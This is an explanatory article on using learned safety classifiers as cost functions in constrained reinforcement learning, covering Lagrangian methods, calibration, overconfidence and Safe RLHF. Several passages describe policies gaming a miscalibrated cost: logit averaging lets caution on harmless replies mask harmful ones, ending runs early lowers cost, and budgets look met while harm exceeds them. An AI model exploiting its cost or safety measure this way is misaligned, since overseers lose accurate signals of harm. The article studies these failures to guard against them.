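# Learned safety classifiers as cost functions in reinforcement learning: calibration, saturation and overconfidence

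## Constrained reinforcement learning with a learned cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its cost under a set limit. Developers can write the cost by hand when the harms are few and easy to detect. Otherwise they can train a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an action is harmful, and use its output as the cost. The policy then learns from any errors the classifier makes, including errors in how confident it is.

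### A robot, a vase and a budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes an imaginary robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it carries no penalty. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption in advance.

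A robot that cleans a home could be rewarded for the floor area it cleans. Each action also has a cost, near 0 for wiping a table and near 1 for sweeping a glass off it. The cost budget, d, is the largest average total cost per cleaning shift that the owner will accept. If each cost is the true probability of harm, a budget of 0.5 allows an average of one harmful action every two shifts. For a text agent, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a language model this way, with one learned model for the reward and another for the cost.

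The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), the budget d, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. For a policy π, the expected totals are

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

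and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The budget d limits the average cost across runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that every run costs at most d, so a robot can meet a budget of 0.5 and still break four things in one run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei list stricter constraints: a limit on the probability of a very costly run, a limit on the average cost over the worst fraction of runs, and a separate limit for each state. They still treat a limit on the expected total cost as the standard form, and most work on learned costs uses it.

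### One round of training

The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which may not fall below zero:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the λ that makes it as small as possible, and it alternates between the two. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant and drops out of the policy's choice. The policy step is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward, r − λc, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) spells out. Then comes the multiplier step, with a step size η:

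$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier λ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit, giving harm more weight in the next policy step, and falls when the cost is below the limit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has two routes. The short one runs past the vases and earns a reward of 10 per shift at an expected cost of 1.5. The long one earns 8 at an expected cost of 0.1. The budget is 0.5, λ starts at 1 and η is 0.5. In the policy step, the short route is worth 10 − 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 9 and the long one 8 − 1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 8.4, so the policy chooses the short route. Its cost exceeds the budget by 1, so the multiplier step raises λ to 1.5. The short route is then worth 8.5 and the long one 8.6, so the next policy step switches to the long route. This puts the robot under budget, so λ drops to 1.3, which makes the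 short route worth more again.

The two routes tie when λ is about 1.43, and λ swings around that value. The best policy within the budget is a mixture that takes the short route on two shifts in seven, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. Real systems change the policy in small gradient steps, so the swings are usually gentler. They also estimate the cost from a sample of runs. Dai and colleagues estimated it with a moving average of the cost model's outputs, and updated the logarithm of λ to keep λ from turning negative.

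*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, calls this alternating scheme the canonical first-order approach to CMDPs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that solving for the multiplier also solves the original problem when that problem is convex or linear. Neural network policies have no such guarantee, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that approximation and sampling errors can push even the expected cost over the limit.

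The method keeps costs down but also reduces reward. Ray and colleagues tested it on 18 simulated robot environments and scaled the results so that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 1 when it ran without any constraint. With a Lagrange multiplier added, PPO's budget violation fell to 0.026 and its reward fell to 0.24. The simulator supplied the cost, a 1 for each unsafe contact and a 0 otherwise, so the tests did not cover errors in the cost.

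### Why developers keep the cost apart from the reward

A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty for harm, instead of using a multiplier, has to choose the size of the penalty before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test environments that Ray and colleagues used, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The constrained version fixes an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it. People usually know what rate of harm they would accept but seldom know what penalty would produce it. Ray and colleagues argue that no formula gives the right penalty before training, that a penalty that is too small yields an unsafe agent, and that one that is too severe may leave the agent unable to learn anything.

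Dai and colleagues tested the fixed penalty on a language model with seven billion parameters, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. The result is consistent with the argument, though it comes from one model, tested by the people who designed the adaptive method.

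Separating the cost from the reward may also make the cost reusable in other tasks. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned rule against hitting people would be useful for a robot in any job, whereas a reward for assembling one product would be of little use for assembling another. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) later reported a related kind of transfer. They reused a learned cost to train an agent with a different body from scratch, without collecting new labels.

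### Why developers learn the cost

According to *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), writing a cost function by hand requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour. Chirra and colleagues note that a self-driving car's cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes and account for every nearby vehicle. A person watching a recording can recognise a dangerous overtake without having defined one, so Chirra and colleagues show an evaluator short segments of the agent's behaviour and ask them to label each segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and safe otherwise. They chose binary labels over a numerical scale because people use scales less consistently.

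Recognising harm is easier than specifying it, but people still disagree about what is harmful. Dai and colleagues used a screening test to select 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, and the agreement rate on safety among those selected was still only 66.53 per cent. Some developers now use another model for the labelling. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a method for training robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, takes its safety scores from a vision-language model and needs no manual cost labels.

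A standing objection to constrained learning is that a cost can be wrong just as a hand-written reward can, so the method may just move the problem from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data work for costs too. That answer is sound, but it makes the method depend on the accuracy of the learned model. Chirra and colleagues observe that such a model is prone to error on states absent from its training data, and that a policy keeps reaching new states as it improves.

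### From a label to a probability

The classifier takes a description of a state and an action and computes a raw score z, the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function maps a logit of 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and 5 to 0.993. A negative logit gives one minus the value for its positive counterpart, so −2 gives 0.12. Because the result lies between 0 and 1, it can be used directly as the cost in a CMDP; *SafeDojo* (2026), another method for training robots, defines its cost on the same range. The classifier scores the current action, while a safety critic estimates the future cost after it.

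Training compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a safe one, through the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

The loss penalizes confident errors heavily. For a harmful example, it is 0.11 if the classifier returns 0.9, 2.3 if it returns 0.1, and 4.6 if it returns 0.01. Chirra and colleagues fit their safety models with this loss, as do Low and Kumar, but both groups reverse the labels so that 1 means safe.

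In principle, the loss is lowest when the classifier's outputs match the true probabilities. If 100 examples look identical to the classifier and 20 of them are harmful, the total loss is minimised at p = 0.2. Chirra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their version, where the best possible output for a state and action is the share of its appearances labelled safe. A neural network trained on a limited number of examples may not reach that optimum. Chirra and colleagues note the lack of calibration in neural network predictions, so they choose which behaviour to send for labelling by its novelty rather than by the network's own uncertainty.

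### Calibration, overconfidence and saturation

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 100 of 500 actions scored at 0.2 are harmful. If the scores are calibrated on the actions that the policy takes, their undiscounted sum over a shift equals, on average, the number of harmful actions in that shift, and a budget on the sum limits that average. If the scores are half the true frequencies, a budget of 0.5 allows an average of one harmful action per shift, even though the training log shows the constraint as met.

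In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) describe a failure of this kind in a cost model fitted to human comparisons between pairs of runs. The model can rank every run correctly and still understate the expected cost, so the policy appears to be within budget when it is over. Real costs have a long tail because, for example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to get into trouble again soon after. The comparisons do not record how bad these worst runs are. A classifier trained on harm labels has a different loss, but the constraint also depends on the size of its scores.

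Accuracy does not reveal whether a safety classifier is overconfident. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that stretching a judge's underlying scores away from the pass mark can leave every verdict unchanged. The same holds for a safety classifier with a cut-off at 0.5. Multiplying all its logits by four lowers the predicted probability of harm for an action with a logit of −1 from 0.27 to 0.018. Every action keeps its classification, so accuracy stays the same, but this action's cost falls by a factor of about fifteen. Calibration does not guarantee a useful cost function either. If 5 per cent of all actions are harmful, a classifier that returns 0.05 for every action is calibrated but gives the policy no guidance.

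Overconfidence is miscalibration in which predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies warrant. Suppose the classifier gives a 0.2 probability of a spill when the robot carries a full tray past a toddler, but 40 per cent of such trips end in one. The score is overconfident but not saturated, because it is well away from 0 and may still respond well to changes in risk, rising to 0.3 if the robot speeds up.

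A saturated classifier returns values so close to 0 or 1 that real differences in risk barely change them. These values can still be correct. If dusting a bookshelf causes harm once in 10,000 attempts and dusting a lamp once in 1,000, the correct scores are 0.0001 and 0.001. The risk differs by a factor of ten, but the cost differs by less than 0.001 because both actions are very safe.

A classifier is dangerous when it both underestimates harm and fails to distinguish between levels of risk. If it returns 0.001 both for an action that causes harm 2 per cent of the time and for one that causes harm 30 per cent of the time, the costs are far too low and do not favour the safer action. An average such as the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, can miss this if such actions are rare in the test data.

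Developers train the classifier on labelled examples and test its calibration before any policy trains on it, while they still have a fixed set of examples to compare it with. If it is overconfident, they can retrain it with regularisation such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, or label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values. They then correct the finished logits using labelled examples that the classifier has not seen. The policy trains against the cost only after these steps, and monitoring has to continue throughout because the policy's actions drift away from the ones that people labelled. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of probabilistic safety judges as rewards, reports deep collapses in the middle of training whose cause is still unknown.

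## Turning safety labels into a cost

A developer who trains a safety classifier has to decide what people will label, which number the classifier will pass to the policy, and whether that number covers an action's immediate harm or the harm that follows later. These choices determine what the budget d limits, so two systems with the same labels and the same d can permit very different amounts of harm.

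### Labels on single actions

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used a classifier of single actions to restrain agents in 25 text adventure games. The player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles, but 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions in expert playthroughs were immoral. The team labelled every morally relevant event in the games' source code, with a severity from 1 to 3, but used these labels only to score the agents. They trained the classifier, a RoBERTa language model, on a separate collection of everyday moral judgements. They gave it each candidate action as a short sentence, such as "I take the lamp", without the scene around it.

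The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow each action. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a penalty κ from that estimate whenever the classifier's score f(a) passed a threshold τ:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau].$$

The last factor is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Setting κ to 10 made the penalty large enough to ban the flagged actions in practice. The agent's immorality score, the summed severity of its immoral acts per episode, fell by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent. The agent's share of the available points barely changed, from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent. Agents that earn under 4 per cent of the points have little performance to lose, so this is weak evidence that such a penalty leaves performance intact.

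Most of the remaining immorality came from the classifier. When the researchers replaced it with their own annotations, the score fell to 0.13. The classifier was right on only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of moral questions.

They also tried the graded score, subtracting 10 × f(a) without a threshold. This did worse on both measures, with an immorality of 2.42 and a completion of 3.08 per cent. They attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores. A harmless action that scores 0.3 loses 3 points of value, and one that scores 0.1 loses 1, so small errors change the order of actions that a threshold would not penalise. The comparison used one penalty strength and one weak classifier, so it cannot show how well-calibrated graded scores would perform.

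Another variant subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action, which matches the modified reward r − λc with λ fixed at 0.5. Immorality was 2.15 with the classifier and 1.26 with the true annotations, both far above the 0.13 under the ban. With a fixed penalty, the agent still gains from a flagged action that adds more than 0.5 to its total reward. In a constrained problem, λ would have kept rising while the agent exceeded its budget.

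A yes-or-no label also gives theft and murder the same cost. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no classifier with one that estimates how pleasant a situation is, immorality was higher overall (2.44), but the gravest kind fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. A developer who cares mostly about the worst harms may need to give them their own labels and costs.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. They trained classifiers to detect killing, stealing, deception and other attributes from both the scene and the choice. The classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8 per cent and caught 89.6 per cent of the choices that had the relevant attribute.

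To reach that recall, the team trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which distorts the probabilities. Suppose that half the training examples are harmful but only 5 per cent of the choices the agent encounters are. If the classifier is calibrated on the training mix, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.05, and a score of 0.9 to one of 0.32. A developer who used these scores directly as a cost would overstate the harm several times over.

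The distortion mattered less to Mujtaba and colleagues because they used the logits only to rank choices. They left the trained agent as it was and mixed its action probabilities with a second set from the classifier:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

The classifier's probabilities come from a softmax, which exponentiates the negated harm logits and rescales them to sum to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the result, so two choices with harm logits of 4 and 6 receive the same probabilities as two with −6 and −4. The method therefore favours the less harmful choice in every scene, but it does not track total harm, which a budget requires.

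On ten test games, the agent trained only for reward scored 29.67 points and committed 162 per cent as many ethical violations as a random player. Giving the agent and the classifier equal weight reduced violations to 100 per cent of the random player's level, but also cut the score to 15.6 points. A different agent, trained from the start with a thresholded penalty like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, scored 27.65 points with violations at 106 per cent. The comparison is rough because the mixed figures average over agents steered on one attribute each, but it favours using the classifier during training, when the agent can find other ways to earn points. Mixing gave more control over a chosen attribute. Giving the killing classifier full weight cut killings to half the random player's rate, while the training penalty left them at 102 per cent.

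### Labels on whole runs

A person can label one recording faster than they can label its thousand steps. The difficulty is to work out which steps earned the label. Chirra and colleagues start from the rule their evaluators follow, that a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe. If q(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step is safe, then the probability that a segment τ is safe is the product

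$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t} q(s_t,a_t).$$

A segment labelled safe adds −log P(τ) to the loss, and one labelled unsafe adds −log(1 − P(τ)). Safe segments raise q for all their steps, while unsafe segments lower it. In an unsafe segment, the gradient with respect to a step's logit is proportional to 1 − q, the step's current probability of harm. An unsafe label therefore mostly affects steps already rated as likely to be harmful, and has little effect on those that often appear in safe segments.

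The product fails on long segments. If every step of a 500-step run has a q of 0.99, P(τ) is 0.0066, and at the start of training, when q is nearer 0.5, it is practically zero. Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients then vanished or exploded. Their method, RLSF, replaces 1 − P(τ) in the loss with the product of the terms 1 − q, which amounts to copying the segment's label onto each of its steps. Training becomes ordinary classification, with some safe steps wrongly labeled unsafe. The new loss is never smaller than the exact loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss.

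A safe state can be counted as a violation if it often appears in segments labelled unsafe. If a cleaning robot crosses the same doorway in ten runs and later breaks a vase in six of them, the best q for the doorway is 0.4. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 wherever q is below a half, so crossing the doorway counts as a violation. Shorter segments reduce the problem but need more labels. The researchers labelled whole episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps in seven robot tasks and single steps in the other four. They also labelled single steps in three driving scenes, because an untrained policy was so unsafe there that every long segment would have been unsafe.

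Because these mistakes all inflate the cost, Chirra and colleagues claim that the learned cost is an upper bound on the true cost, so any policy that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget. Their proof assumes that the true cost of each step is 0 or 1, that an unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe, that the labelled data covers every state and action, and that the classifier reaches the exact optimum of its loss. The condition on labels is stricter than necessary, because an unsafe step keeps its cost of 1 as long as evaluators miss it less than half the time. If they miss it six times in ten, its q is 0.6, its cost is 0, and the bound fails. The experiments did not test the claim against human error, because a script with access to the true cost produced all the labels. The coverage and optimum conditions are harder to accept, since a neural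 network has to extrapolate to states it has not seen.

RLSF limits those guesses through its choice of runs to label. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, which gives similar states the same code. It sends a run to the evaluator if enough of the run's states have codes that haven't appeared in any labelled run, so it makes fewer requests as the policy's behaviour becomes familiar. In one comparison, this rule made about 1,950 requests and gave better results than rival rules with 2,000. One rival picked the runs on which the classifier was least certain. That rule works poorly with an overconfident classifier, because a confident miss isn't selected for the label that would correct it. RLSF's novelty sampling can also leave errors uncorrected, because it stops requesting labels for familiar states even if they are wrongly scored.

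Overestimates of cost may also last longer than underestimates. Chirra and colleagues hypothesize that a policy keeps visiting places where the estimated cost is too low, which brings in corrective labels, but avoids places where it is too high, so those estimates are never corrected. This would explain why policies became too cautious when the store of past labels was small.

TraCeS, a method by Low and Kumar, assigns blame for an unsafe run differently. Its model estimates the probability that the run has been safe up to each step, and scores each step by the factor it multiplies that probability by. If the estimates after three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the second step has a factor of 1 and gets no blame, and the third has a factor of one third. The product of all the factors is the estimated probability that the whole run is safe, so the model can learn from one label per run. Each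 step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor, so the costs sum to the negative logarithm of the probability for the whole run.

A run counted as unsafe only when its total true cost exceeded a hidden budget, which was 25 in the experiments, so the learned cost peaked just after the running total reached 25. The classifier assigns a much higher cost to a robot's twenty-sixth collision than to its third, although both do the same damage, and it needs a memory of the run to distinguish them. The learned cost therefore measures how close the run is to exceeding the budget rather than the risk of the individual action.

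Low and Kumar require at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe, which they turn into a limit of −log 0.9, or 0.105, on the average total cost. Without discounting, meeting this limit guarantees the 90 per cent if the model is calibrated, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. But they discount later steps, which weakens the guarantee. With γ at 0.99, a run whose probability of safety drops to 0.5 at step 200 has a discounted cost of 0.093, so a policy could meet the limit even if all its runs were like this.

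In the tests, TraCeS nevertheless kept the average true cost under 25 on all twelve tasks. On the eight tasks from one benchmark suite, RLSF averaged a cost below 6 on five and exceeded the budget on one, at 33.8, even though RLSF was given the budget and TraCeS was not. Guilt by association would produce low costs like these. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks. Here too, the labels came from a script.

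### Comparisons with a safe or unsafe label

Labels of safe and unsafe cannot express that one harmful reply is worse than another. Dai and colleagues therefore collected both labels and comparisons for Safe RLHF. Annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked pairs of replies to the same prompt by harmfulness. The cost model gives each reply y a score C(y), which can be any real number. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful reply, the loss is

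$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the standard model of pairwise choice, named after Bradley and Terry, and it pushes the more harmful reply's score above the other's. The remaining terms are the cross-entropy loss with C as the logit, and they push harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it. If one reply gives tips for shoplifting and another gives instructions for a bomb, the label terms treat them alike and the comparison separates them.

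The label terms also set where zero falls. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so a cost model trained on comparisons alone has no natural point at which a reply becomes unacceptable. Li and colleagues reported that a model of this kind underestimated expected cost. To correct this, they add a margin to the comparison term, so that the worse run has to outscore the better one by a set amount. The margin spreads out the scores and lengthens their upper tail, which raises the cost of the worst runs relative to the others, but the scale of the budget still has to come from some outside reference.

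### Probability, verdict or logit

Once the classifier is trained, the developer can pass the policy its probability, a 0/1 verdict at a threshold, or the logit. Suppose that a language model gives 90 per cent of its replies a logit of −5 and the other 10 per cent a logit of +20. The average cost depends heavily on the form:

| Form of the cost | What the budget limits | Average cost in the example |
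| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, σ(z) | The share of harmful replies, if the scores are calibrated | 0.106 |
| Verdict, 1 if σ(z) > 0.5 | The share of replies that the classifier flags | 0.10 |
| Logit, z | The average raw score, which matches no fixed rate of harm | −2.5 |
| Rectified logit, max(0, z) | The average amount by which replies exceed the boundary | 2.0 |

With a budget of 0.05, the policy is over the limit whether the cost is the probability or the verdict. The same policy easily passes if the rule is that the mean logit must not exceed zero. Moving the safe replies' logits from −5 to −10 would lower the mean by another 4.5 without preventing any harm. Extra caution on harmless questions therefore lets the policy give more harmful answers elsewhere and still pass.

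If the cost is the predicted probability that a reply is unsafe, it cannot fall below zero, so safe replies do little to offset unsafe ones. This cost has two other weaknesses, which are that every calibration error carries over to the budget and that the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

A verdict is less sensitive to overconfidence than a probability, because scaling up the logits doesn't change which side of a 0.5 threshold they fall on. But a verdict treats any risk below the threshold as zero. If a robot takes ten actions that each have a 0.3 probability of causing harm, the expected number of harms is 3, which is also the sum of the probabilities. The verdicts sum to 0 with a threshold of 0.5 and to 10 with a threshold of 0.2. RLSF avoids this problem in theory by assuming that every step is either safe or unsafe.

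Safe RLHF uses the logit as the cost. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. They judge that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead and add a constant to it to make the limit stricter. The average can still meet the limit when some replies are harmful, as in the example.

### The case against Safe RLHF's cost, and for it

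Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model and how it enforces the cost limit. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels in training. Five replies to a prompt yield ten pairs but only five labels, and training the model to give one safe reply a higher cost than another can push that cost above zero, into the harmful range.

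The count is correct, but it does not fit the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper, which includes two label terms for every pair. Suppose two safe replies score +0.5 and −0.5. The comparison pushes the higher score up with a strength of σ(−1), or 0.27, while its label pushes it down with a strength of σ(0.5), or 0.62. In every pair that includes the highest-scoring safe reply, the net push on its score is downward while that score is above zero, so the score falls however many pairs there are. This assumes that each reply has its own independent score and that the rankings never place a safe reply above a harmful one. A network that shares its parameters across replies can still make the mistake, but the number of pairs does not make it inevitable.

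Their evidence that the cost model reacts to alarming words is stronger. In one example, a reply told a novelist's character to call a locksmith, and the cost model rated it unsafe. People also judged 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted 94 of them, of which people confirmed 86 as safe. The researchers' own classifier accepted 786, of which people confirmed 714. The older cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 safe replies as harmful. On its developers' own test data, a cost model of the same design classified about 86 per cent of replies correctly, so differences in prompts and labelling rules probably explain part of the gap. The share of accepted replies that were safe was almost the same for both models, at 91.5 per cent for the older model and 90.8 per cent for the new classifier. The new classifier raised far fewer false alarms but still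 accepted 72 harmful replies.

Pandit and colleagues use the probability σ(z) as the cost, from a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled replies without comparisons. They also drop the adjustable multiplier, on the grounds that it takes tuning and satisfies the limit only on average over training. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

with λ fixed. For rewards between 0 and R_max, a short argument shows what this guarantees. The best policy within the budget pays no penalty, so the optimum of the new objective must do at least as well. Its reward advantage over that policy is at most R_max, and its penalty cannot be larger than the advantage. The violation is therefore at most R_max/λ. With a top reward of 10, holding the violation to 0.01 takes a λ of 1,000. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum and to the learned cost, and in practice the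 researchers chose a moderate λ by trial.

The new penalty is still a function of the average. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it enforces safety in expectation and not for each reply, so the objection about averages applies to both methods. Certifiable Safe RLHF avoids the cancellation in the table because it uses probabilities instead of logits. Another option is to keep the logits and rectify each one before averaging, which gives 2.0 in the example, so the policy fails. Pandit and colleagues warn that a constraint on every reply would make training focus on the worst violation. An average of rectified scores is less sensitive to the worst violation, though an overconfident logit of +20 still counts four times as much as one of +5.

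Human judges preferred the new system's replies for harmlessness, with a win rate of 0.595 over 1,172 prompts, counting each tie as half a win. The two systems differ in both the cost and the penalty, so the result cannot show which change helped.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of replies to its evaluation prompts that annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. This figure counts harmful replies directly, so cancellation between logits could not have hidden them. However, each round after the first also added new attacks to the training prompts. Dai and colleagues also tried using the logits of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. The comparisons evidently supplied information that the labels lacked, most likely the differences in severity among replies with the same label. Dai and colleagues did not try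 the classifier's probabilities, so the experiment does not test the proposal of Pandit and colleagues.

### Harm now and harm later

A chatbot that answers one question finishes its episode in a single action, so immediate and eventual harm are the same. For a robot or a long-running software agent, they differ. A classifier trained on single actions learns the probability that the action itself causes harm. If it is instead trained on whole recordings, with each step given its recording's label, it learns the probability that a run containing that step is harmful at some point.

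Only the probabilities of immediate harm can be meaningfully added up. Suppose that a robot's run has 100 steps, each with an independent 0.001 probability of a run-ending accident. The immediate probabilities sum to 0.1, close to the true accident probability of 0.095. A perfect classifier of eventual harm returns 0.095 at the first step, slightly less at the second, and 0.001 at the last. Over a run that ends without an accident, its scores add up to 4.9, because they count the risk at each step again at every earlier step. A budget of 0.5 then looks impossible to meet, so the penalty weight λ keeps rising, and the policy can lower its cost simply by ending the run early.

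Whether an action eventually leads to harm also depends on the policy that acts from then on. A hasty robot that enters the kitchen with a full tray might spill it in 30 per cent of runs, and a careful one in 5 per cent. A classifier trained on the hasty robot's recordings will still assign a cost of 0.3 to entering after the policy has become careful.

A safety critic handles both problems. It estimates the expected total cost from an action onwards, given that the current policy chooses all later actions:

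$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_C^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Training fits the critic to this equation on fresh runs, so its estimates follow the policy as it changes. If h(s, a) is the probability of immediate harm and the first harm ends the run, a critic for the probability of failure satisfies

$$F^\pi(s,a) = h(s,a) + \big(1-h(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

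In the 100-step example, F is 0.095 at the first step, the same number that the classifier of eventual harm returned, but the developer uses it differently. The critic's estimate at the start of a run is already the total that the budget limits, and the developer uses later estimates to compare actions rather than adding them together. TraCeS avoids double counting in another way, by basing each step's cost only on the change in the probability of safety.

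The critic learns from the costs that the classifier supplies, so even a perfectly trained critic inherits the classifier's errors.

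## Why outputs pile up near 0 and 1, and how to measure it

A safety classifier can keep growing more confident long after its accuracy stops improving, because larger logits continue to reduce its training loss. Developers distort the scores further when they reduce annotators' disagreement to a yes or no, balance the training set, or use the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. When harm is rare, a classifier that misses half of it can still have a calibration error below 1 per cent.

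### Training after the last mistake

Training adjusts each logit according to the slope of the cross-entropy loss, which is the prediction minus the label:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = p - y.$$

For a harmful example (y = 1) with a logit of 2, p is 0.88 and the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.12, so the next gradient step raises the logit. At a logit of 5 the slope is −0.007, which still pushes the logit up, but more weakly. The slope reaches zero only at p = 1, which no finite logit gives. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any classification.

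Data are "separable" if a classifier can sort them without error. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on such data. The logit in this model is a weighted sum of the input's features. They proved that the direction of the weights converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the two classes, while their size keeps growing because no finite weights minimise the loss. This growth is slow. If a single weight supplies the logit of a single harmful example, the logit rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting.

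The extra confidence increases the loss on new data. Suppose a classifier is right on all its training examples but on only 90 per cent of new actions, and every logit is either 3 or −3. It is then about 95 per cent confident each time. If further training doubles the logits, confidence rises to 99.8 per cent, but accuracy on new actions stays at 90 per cent. The average training loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002, while the loss on new actions rises from 0.35 to 0.60. Stopping early would limit this, but it may also prevent improvements to the decision boundary, which Soudry and colleagues show can continue even while the loss on held-out data gets worse.

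### Labels that hide disagreement

Suppose ten annotators watch a robot pass a full cup over a laptop, and seven call it harmful. If the dataset records only the majority verdict, the target is 1 and training pushes the logit up indefinitely. If it records the share, the slope of the loss is p − 0.7, so training stops pushing at a logit of 0.85, where the slope is zero. Such disagreement is common. Even the screened annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. However, the share estimates how many people would object, which can differ from the probability that the laptop gets wet.

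Test sets can lose the same information. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) builds a yes-or-no benchmark from seven safety datasets, one of which has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. It counts ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and drops the 3s. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases where a good classifier should give an intermediate probability. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead compares its predicted risks with graded targets derived from the output probabilities of language models. Neither work measures how much overconfidence forced labels cause, so that part of the explanation is based on the slope of the loss.

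### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier can produce extreme logits for inputs unlike any in its training set. If the logit is a weighted sum of features, an input whose features are three times as large as any seen in training can get a logit three times as extreme. The cross-entropy loss does not penalise this, because it is computed only on the training examples.

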